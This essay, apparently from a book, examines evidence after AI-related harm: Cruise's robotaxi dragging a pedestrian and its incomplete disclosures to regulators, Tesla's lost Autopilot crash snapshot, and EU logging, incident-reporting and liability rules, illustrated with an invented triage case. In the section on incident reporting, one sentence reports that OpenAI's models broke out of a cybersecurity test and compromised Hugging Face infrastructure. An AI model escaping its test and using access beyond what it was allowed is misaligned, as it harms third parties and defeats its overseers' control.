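The cameras on Austin's school buses gave outsiders some evidence that Waymo did not control. In two crashes involving Cruise and Tesla, nearly all the evidence was in the car or on its maker's servers. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along the street, and the company failed to tell regulators about the dragging. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, hit and killed a woman. Tesla told her family's lawyers that it didn't have the car's record of the crash.

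### Twelve seconds in San Francisco

The fullest account of the Cruise crash comes from two firms the company hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees ride services, but redacted parts of Exponent's as confidential.

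On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back in front of the Cruise car. Exponent timed each event relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
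| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The car's software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

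The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. At night, people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 or 1.2 seconds, so even a quick driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have needed about 3.1 seconds but had only 2.9. Exponent also says the Cruise car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to that collision. This seems too generous to Cruise, because by Exponent's calculation the car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her.

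### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software selected a response based partly on where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the position of nearby objects just before impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. This triggered a manoeuvre to pull over into the outermost lane, instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

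The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. Exponent calls the misjudged collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By Exponent's own account, though, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. This resembles the earlier example of two agents that jointly misdirect a refund. Which error is called the root cause could matter if different teams or suppliers were responsible for the map and the collision software.

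The car stopped dragging the woman only because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. The manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked her after the impact. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

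### What Cruise showed to whom

Cruise's 45-second video of the whole event was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system didn't alert staff until 6:28, after all the car's other data had uploaded. At 3:45 an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before the briefings began at 10:05. Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself".

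| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second clip that ended just before the car hit the woman | Nothing; a background statement said the car had stopped immediately |
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video on 3 October, reportedly with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | The full video on 3 October, which froze or went black after the impact; a complete copy three hours later | Nothing in the meeting or the first two written reports; the third report described it |
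| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Probably the full video on 3 October, with connection problems; a complete copy on 13 October | Nothing in the first meeting |
| CPUC | By Cruise's account, the CPUC declined an offer of the video on 3 October; a complete copy on 19 October | The CPUC later accused Cruise of giving incomplete information |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video on 3 October, several times and without problems | Nothing until officials saw the dragging and asked |

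The DMV, which licenses driverless cars, learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

### Mistake or concealment

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that said the Cruise car had caused the original collision. The best evidence for this view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video within hours and played it without trouble to the city's police and fire departments, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do.

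Some evidence points the other way. Two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. After the NHTSA meeting, staff wrote in their notes that whether the car had moved after impact was "not discussed", and nobody called the agency to say that it had. Cruise also kept giving reporters the short clip and the false statement well into the afternoon, although its leaders already knew what had happened.

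Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. GM was also its client. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

The omissions from the written reports are harder to blame on a bad connection. NHTSA's reporting order asked for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the reports mainly to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first one, due within a day. Before filing the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates on the incident or the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal filed the same account again. Cruise described the dragging only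 in its 30-day report, after its chief legal officer had spoken to GM. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, an admission that went well beyond Quinn Emanuel's findings.

Cruise could also choose which questions to test. The morning after the crash, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, suggested simulating what the Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. According to Luu's notes, he thought the result "might be quite powerful". The question was fair, and the answer might well have helped Cruise. But the injured woman had more reason to ask whether the car would have stayed still if it had located her correctly. Only Cruise had the software and data to run either simulation.

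### Penalties and closure

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The company never returned to driverless passenger service, so there is no road data from that service on whether the repair worked. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

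The fines were small by comparison. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in the criminal case. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. The crash was not the only reason. GM also cited the cost of expanding such a service and growing competition.

### The snapshot that Tesla could not find

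At about 9:14 p.m. on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The unlit road ended at a T-junction. His Model S passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

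Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, use court records to trace the missing data. The car automatically saved a collision snapshot (camera footage and data on what its software had detected) and uploaded it to Tesla, whose server confirmed receipt within moments. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which marked the file for deletion but did not immediately erase it.

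Tesla should have been able to find its copy of the snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes an index that the company can search by the identification number of a car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. Yet Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it had received no snapshot. David Shoemaker, an Autopilot manager, testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy, most likely along with a large batch of other files. At the trial, Tesla's lawyer gave jurors a different impression, saying, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did."

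The police had come close to getting the car's own copy. In June 2019 the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, David Riso, took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre where, according to Riso, a technician told him the data was corrupted. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the technician had no training in recovering forensic data. The technician later swore that he had never switched the computer on, but it had transmitted data on the day of the visit, and Tesla withdrew his account. Switching it on was risky because the computer could then update itself and overwrite files marked for deletion.

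### How a hacker recovered it

The Highway Patrol still had the computer in 2024, when the plaintiffs' lawyers retrieved it. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held. The lawyers had hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart, and he strongly opposed this. He copied its contents directly from the chips instead, while a former Secret Service specialist checked each step and Tesla's representatives watched. The specialist then made identical copies for the parties.

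Working from a copy, greentheonly found the snapshot within minutes, along with the log entry showing that Tesla had received the original. He used the data to make a video that overlaid the camera footage with what the software had detected and the path it was planning.

### Two readings of one video

Both sides used the reconstruction, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, then planning a path through the Tahoe. Tesla said this proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs said it proved the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him or brake.

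Tesla compared the crash with what would have happened with an attentive driver in the same car, while the plaintiffs compared it with what would have happened with the same driver in a better-designed car. Both readings could be right, because a driver watching the road could probably have seen the flashing red light at the junction long before the car detected the Tahoe, and Tesla sold a system that it knew some people would use inattentively.

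The distances give Tesla some support. At 62 mph the car covered about 91 feet per second, so it detected the vehicle about 1.9 seconds before impact and the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds before. An alert at 1.9 seconds would probably have come too late for a man searching the floor, because drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The car did issue an alert 1.65 seconds before impact, but it did not prevent the crash.

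Automatic braking might have done more. If the car had braked at 0.7 times the force of gravity (22.5 feet per second squared) from 170 feet away, its speed at the Tahoe would have been

v = √(91² − 2 × 22.5 × 170) ≈ 25 feet per second,

or about 17 mph. This is an optimistic figure, because real brakes need a moment to take effect and software may need longer to be sure of what it has detected. Tesla also argued that McGee had disabled automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, and its representative testified that the 2019 system was not designed to brake for a collision at a T-junction.

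To test the point about the accelerator, someone would have to run the 2019 software on the recorded data with only that input changed. Greentheonly had recovered a record of what the car did, but Tesla was the party equipped to run that test.

Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists the plaintiffs' other arguments, which depended less on the snapshot. Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access divided highways, but drivers could switch it on wherever there were lane markings. If the system locked a driver out for ignoring its warnings, the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla said the system had locked McGee out 23 times in three months and offered this as proof of misuse, but it is also evidence that the lockout didn't work.

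### The verdict and the appeal

The court dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, and the claims that Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn drivers went to trial in July 2025. On 1 August the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla.

The jury awarded a total of $329 million (Chakraborty, *Jury awards $329M in fatal Florida crash*), including about $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed 33% of the compensation, or about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. It had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

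In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to a federal court in Atlanta. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, but would not reduce them if it is based on the full $129 million.

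Other cases may produce less public evidence. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled more of its pending cases before trial since the verdict. One concerned a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. The terms are confidential. A settlement can suit a family that needs money soon and doesn't want to relive a death in court, but it denies other drivers a public examination of what went wrong.

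### Who kept the car

Who held the hardware helps explain why the evidence emerged so differently in the two cases. San Francisco's police let Cruise take its car back instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise's staff may not have known this mattered, but the police gave up the complete record for a partial one. In Florida, the police kept the computer for five years. If Riso had left it at the service centre, the plaintiffs would probably have gone to trial without the snapshot.

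Cruise had its crash record within hours but failed to explain it, and Tesla, which had its record within moments, later said it couldn't find it. Each company could have shown how its car had failed sooner than anyone else could, but doing so might have lost it permits, sales or lawsuits. This incentive to withhold the record is a reason not to leave the only copy with the maker, though it doesn't prove that either company acted in bad faith.

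Police custody may help less in future. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. Stronger security also protects owners from thieves and hackers, so instead of simply weakening it, a maker could give investigators a way to copy the data without switching the computer on.

### The makers' reasons

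Tesla's argument about driver misuse is serious, and the jury largely accepted it. McGee was speeding, looking away from the road and ignoring a manual that told him to stay in control. But in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to improve its safeguards against misuse, after regulators judged them insufficient. A maker that can foresee misuse can sometimes prevent it more easily than millions of drivers can.

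Honest error is also plausible. Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, though the plaintiffs' lawyers still believe it had. In another case, over a crash near Houston, lawyers who had suspected Tesla of deleting data later told Kushner's publisher that it had not. Even an accidental loss leaves an injured person without evidence. Bloom made Tesla pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the snapshot, a remedy that did not require proof of intent.

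Outsiders can't fully check Exponent's work, mainly because of trade secrets. The published version redacts much of how the collision software ranks injuries and chooses a response. A rival could learn from those details, but without them independent engineers can't judge whether the rules were sensible. Courts and regulators can often resolve this by letting experts read the material under a duty of confidentiality.

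Crash records can also contain sensitive personal information. Riso sought McGee's usual routes and phone activity, and Cruise's cameras had filmed a woman's severe injuries. Vogt reportedly wanted to show the media only four seconds of video, partly to spare viewers those injuries. That clip would also have left out the Cruise car's collision with her, so the concern for privacy also served the company's interests. Cruise could have protected her by withholding the images and still disclosed that the car had dragged her.

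### American reporting rules since the crashes

NHTSA issued its standing order on crash reports in 2021, two years after the Key Largo crash. By 2023 the order required a company like Cruise to report an injury crash within one day and to update the report after ten days and again later. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and no longer have to report damage below $1,000. NHTSA said the changes would remove unnecessary burdens.

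The longer deadline could improve the first report, because Cruise's engineers needed most of a day to work out what had happened. But the regulator may also hear about a dangerous fault four days later, while the same software is still driving the rest of the fleet. Cruise's later omissions had little to do with the deadline, since its engineers had presented a chart of the dragging to senior staff two hours before the paralegal filed the first report.

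In December 2024 NHTSA also adopted a rule extending the pre-crash period that ordinary event data recorders cover from 5 seconds to 20. These recorders store data such as speed and braking, so they would have shown how fast McGee was going, but not that his car had detected a pedestrian.

Neither change gives an injured person the maker's full record. In the United States, that person usually has to sue and ask a judge to order its release, while new European rules set out separate disclosure rights. Even with a court order, the Florida plaintiffs needed a computer that the police had happened to keep.

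## European rules on logs, incident reports and evidence

European lawmakers have tried to make access to evidence less dependent on luck than it was in the Florida case against Tesla. The AI Act requires companies that make or use high-risk AI systems to keep logs and report serious incidents. A new Product Liability Directive lets injured people demand evidence from the maker in court. But the AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet, and the directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

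### A patient sent home

In an invented case, Ona Petraitė, who is 56, comes to a public hospital in Vilnius on 1 March 2029 with nausea and an aching jaw. A nurse types her symptoms and readings into a triage system, which a vendor built around a rented language model and first sold in autumn 2028. The system rates her level 5, the least urgent. The nurse agrees and sends her home, where she has a heart attack that night. An ambulance takes her to another hospital, and she survives with lasting damage to her heart.

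Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The Act calls the vendor the system's "provider" and the hospital its "deployer". Software that assesses a patient's symptoms will usually also be a medical device, in which case the rules for medical devices apply as well.

### What the log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that let the provider and deployer monitor it in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor, as provider, and the hospital, as deployer, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

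Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. A triage vendor could plausibly argue that its log needs only one line, with the time, a case number, the software version, "level 5" and the nurse's acceptance. That line would help the hospital count ratings, but it leaves out Ona's symptoms.

Exact replay requires a record of every model response and outside input, in order, as SymTrace's conditions showed. The table compares the records an investigator would want with those Article 12 requires.

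| Record | What it allows | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, case and rating | Counting how often the system gives each rating | Almost certainly |
| Symptoms and readings as the system received them | Running the same case many times | Not expressly |
| Exact model, prompt and settings | Running the right version | Not expressly |
| Every model response and database result | Exact replay from the recording | Not expressly |
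| Random seed and the rest of the batch | Getting the same answer from a fresh run | Not expressly |

A log that meets only the minimum would therefore not allow exact replay, or even statistical reproduction. The records in the second and third rows matter most to Ona. With them, an engineer could submit her case to the old version 200 times. If it rates her level 5 in 190 runs, the system consistently misjudges patients like her. If it does so in six, she was unlucky, though a hospital might still find a 3% rate unacceptable. Exact replay would return the same rating, but it could reveal a fault in the ordinary code, such as a step that dropped "aching jaw" from the nurse's note.

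A regulator could read Article 12 more strictly, because it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a triage decision is hard to trace if the log omits the patient's symptoms. Storage is a weak reason to omit them, since at 100 kilobytes a visit, a hospital with 80,000 emergency visits a year would need only 8 gigabytes a year.

The vendor has a better excuse if the model company holds part of the record. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps a rule that the vendor and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. A careful vendor would use that agreement to obtain call records and notice of model changes, but the rule doesn't mention either.

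### Deadlines for reporting

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no more than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

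The deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the first hospital hears about Ona on 6 March and tells the vendor on 9 March. The report is due on 21 March if the hospital's knowledge counts, and on 24 March if only the vendor's does. It may also be that neither learns of the incident, so the deadline never starts. The first hospital's records show a patient who went home and didn't return, which is what they would show after a correct rating. Article 26 obliges the hospital to tell the vendor immediately about any serious incident it identifies, but it may not identify this one because another hospital treated the heart attack.

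A vendor that blames the nurse may also conclude that its system led to no serious incident and that it has nothing to report. Article 73 sets a lower threshold for deaths, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

If the triage system is a medical device, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental-rights law. The vendor would report Ona's injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which normally allows 15 days, but only 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. If the system rated women's heart attacks as less urgent than men's, the vendor might also have to file an AI Act report for discrimination.

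Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft for comment on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

A separate reporting duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones.

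California's reporting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers only developers of the largest models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. A vendor that rents its model would not have to report Ona's case. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so an injured person could not get one that way.

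### Urgent repair and preserved evidence

Article 73 also requires the vendor to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for causes.

This rule protects the evidence less than it seems to. The vendor must inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. The ban covers investigations that alter the system, so a vendor could claim that its patch is a repair and not an investigation. The rule also appears in a paragraph about what happens after the report, so a vendor that changes the prompt on day 2 and reports on day 14 might claim that it didn't break the rule. The wording leaves room for that argument, but a regulator should reject it because it would defeat the rule's purpose.

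The vendor has good reason to hurry, because the hospital sees about 220 emergency patients a day and the AI Act separately obliges a provider to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks its rules. As in the refund case, the vendor should probably copy everything before it changes anything, while the hospital returns to triage by nurses alone. The vendor can then send a short, incomplete report and install the patch. Copying software costs much less than impounding a car. However, the vendor can't copy the weights of a rented model, and a hospital that has cut its triage staff may put patients at risk by switching the system off.

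The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Ona's vendor rents its model from another company, so a national authority supervises the vendor instead. The AI Office may use the records it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which do not include helping an injured person win compensation.

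### An explanation from the hospital

Article 86 gives Ona a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most systems in Annex III, when a decision based on one significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The hospital, as deployer, must provide the explanation.

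The hospital could probably comply by writing that the system read Ona's symptoms and rated them level 5, and that the nurse agreed. Ona would then know that software had taken part, but not why it chose level 5. An engineer could tell her more by changing "aching jaw" to "chest pain" and checking whether the rating rises. But Article 86 does not clearly require such a test, and the hospital would need the vendor's help and the old version of the system to run it.

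Data protection law already gives a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to her data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Ona might struggle to use this right, because a nurse made the final decision.

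### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Logging and six-month retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Incident reports and limits on altering the system (Article 73) | Formally in application since 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Formally in application since 2 August 2026 |
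| Incident reports for medical devices | In application |
| Product Liability Directive | Only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and only through national law |

Articles 73 and 86, the middle two AI Act rows, kept their original date because they are outside the three sections of the Act that the 2026 regulation postponed. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The most natural reading is that neither article can have much effect until December 2027. National supervision is also uneven. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authorities.

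A triage system that is also a medical device would fall under both postponed dates. The earlier date should apply because emergency triage is an Annex III use, but this isn't explicit in the regulation.

Until then, a patient like Ona would have to rely mainly on the medical-device rules, which already require incident reports and set nearly the same limit on altering a device before informing the authorities.

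The 2026 regulation may also discourage thorough repairs. A high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. If the vendor sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other hospitals without complying. After a failure, the vendor therefore has a reason to prefer a small patch to a redesign, which would trigger requirements for logging, documentation and an assessment of the whole system. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may well include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

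### Making the vendor show its records

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, treats software as a product. Ona can claim compensation from the vendor without proving that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Makers know far more about their products than injured people do, and Chambers, a legal publisher, considers a stronger right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation.

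Under Article 9, Ona first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the vendor to present this evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the raw log runs to millions of lines. The vendor can ask for relevant evidence from Ona too, such as her medical history.

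If she can't prove a defect, Article 10 has the court presume one when the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of breaking those safety rules. She can't rely on that example yet because the AI Act's logging rules don't apply yet.

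If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, Ona needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the heart attack would have done the same damage if she had stayed in the hospital.

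A single wrong rating isn't necessarily a defect, because nurses make mistakes too. The vendor may truthfully say that its system misses fewer heart attacks than nurses do. But as with Waymo's pedestrian figures, a better average can hide a worse result for one group. To show that the system does worse for women, Ona needs other patients' records as well as her own.

Another gap in Article 9 is that it covers only evidence the vendor has at its disposal, so a vendor that lawfully deleted its logs after six months has none to disclose. Tesla's account of its missing snapshot raises a similar difficulty. A court could still find that the missing evidence made proof excessively difficult for Ona, but she would have to persuade the court that a defect was likely.

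### Trade secrets and other patients

The vendor may regard its prompts and test results as trade secrets, but Article 9 doesn't let it withhold them on that ground alone. The court weighs the vendor's interest in secrecy when deciding what to order, and it can protect what the vendor discloses, for example by limiting who may read it or closing part of a hearing. If the vendor still refuses, it faces the presumption of defect, which would be hard to rebut without the evidence it is withholding. This seems fair to both sides in the case, but it does less for other hospitals that use the same system, because they may never learn what the court saw.

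Logging also conflicts with privacy. The 2026 regulation leaves data protection law in place, so a company may still collect only the personal data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. A triage log contains patients' symptoms, which are among the most sensitive data a company can hold. The vendor's lawyers might reasonably advise deleting the log after six months, since nearly all the patients in it will have come to no harm by then.

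That is much too soon for many lawsuits. Under the directive, Ona has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. For injuries that take years to appear, people can sue up to 25 years after the maker placed the product on the market, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). It advises businesses to consider keeping detailed records. If Ona first sees a lawyer in October 2029, her log may have been deleted on 1 September.

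The patient can protect her own record by acting early. Data protection law lets her ask the hospital for a copy of her data and ask it to keep data that it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim. Neither right covers the other women's records that would reveal a pattern. The vendor could keep those records longer if it removed names and restricted access, but linking each rating to the patient's later outcome requires some way of identifying her.

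### Three countries and twelve drafts

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The law firm Reed Smith lists three that had adopted their laws by July: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve more had prepared drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. A patient can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country is late, she has to rely mostly on its older law.

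Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that national versions of the directive differ in the scope of disclosure, and warns that claimants may shop around for the most favourable court. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that an official Swedish inquiry proposed leaving out the disclosure rules, because other Swedish laws already cover the subject, but keeping the presumptions for complex products.

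The directive mainly covers makers, so it doesn't help Ona sue the hospital for relying on a bad rating. The Commission proposed, and later withdrew, a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order both makers and users of high-risk systems to disclose and preserve evidence. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after a series of incidents involving AI agents. The European Parliament is divided. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Green member answered the argument about innovation by comparing AI failures to a phone charger exploding in someone's house.

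### What injured people have received

These rules are too new for anyone to know whether they help people like Ona. The best evidence of what happened without them is *What Comes After Harm?*, in which Xiao, Zou and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents that volunteers had added to a public database before December 2024. The researchers used a language model to read the reports on each incident and record who did what afterwards.

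| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Legal action begun | 16.6% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 11.4% |
| Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 4.4% |

The statements included denials and excuses as well as apologies. AI companies changed a system's design in 109 incidents and paid compensation in 53. The amounts varied widely. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay a businessman €3,800 because its search suggestions had harmed his reputation, while a background-check company provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by its errors.

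The 6.1% figure is rough. The language model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions they checked, but the check included only about 20 incidents for each kind of action. If the model wrongly found compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for nearly half of the 65 cases. The count probably also misses some compensation, because the database relies on public reports, which omit confidential settlements, and many lawsuits were unfinished. Some incidents also had no obvious person to pay. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 51% and 6%.
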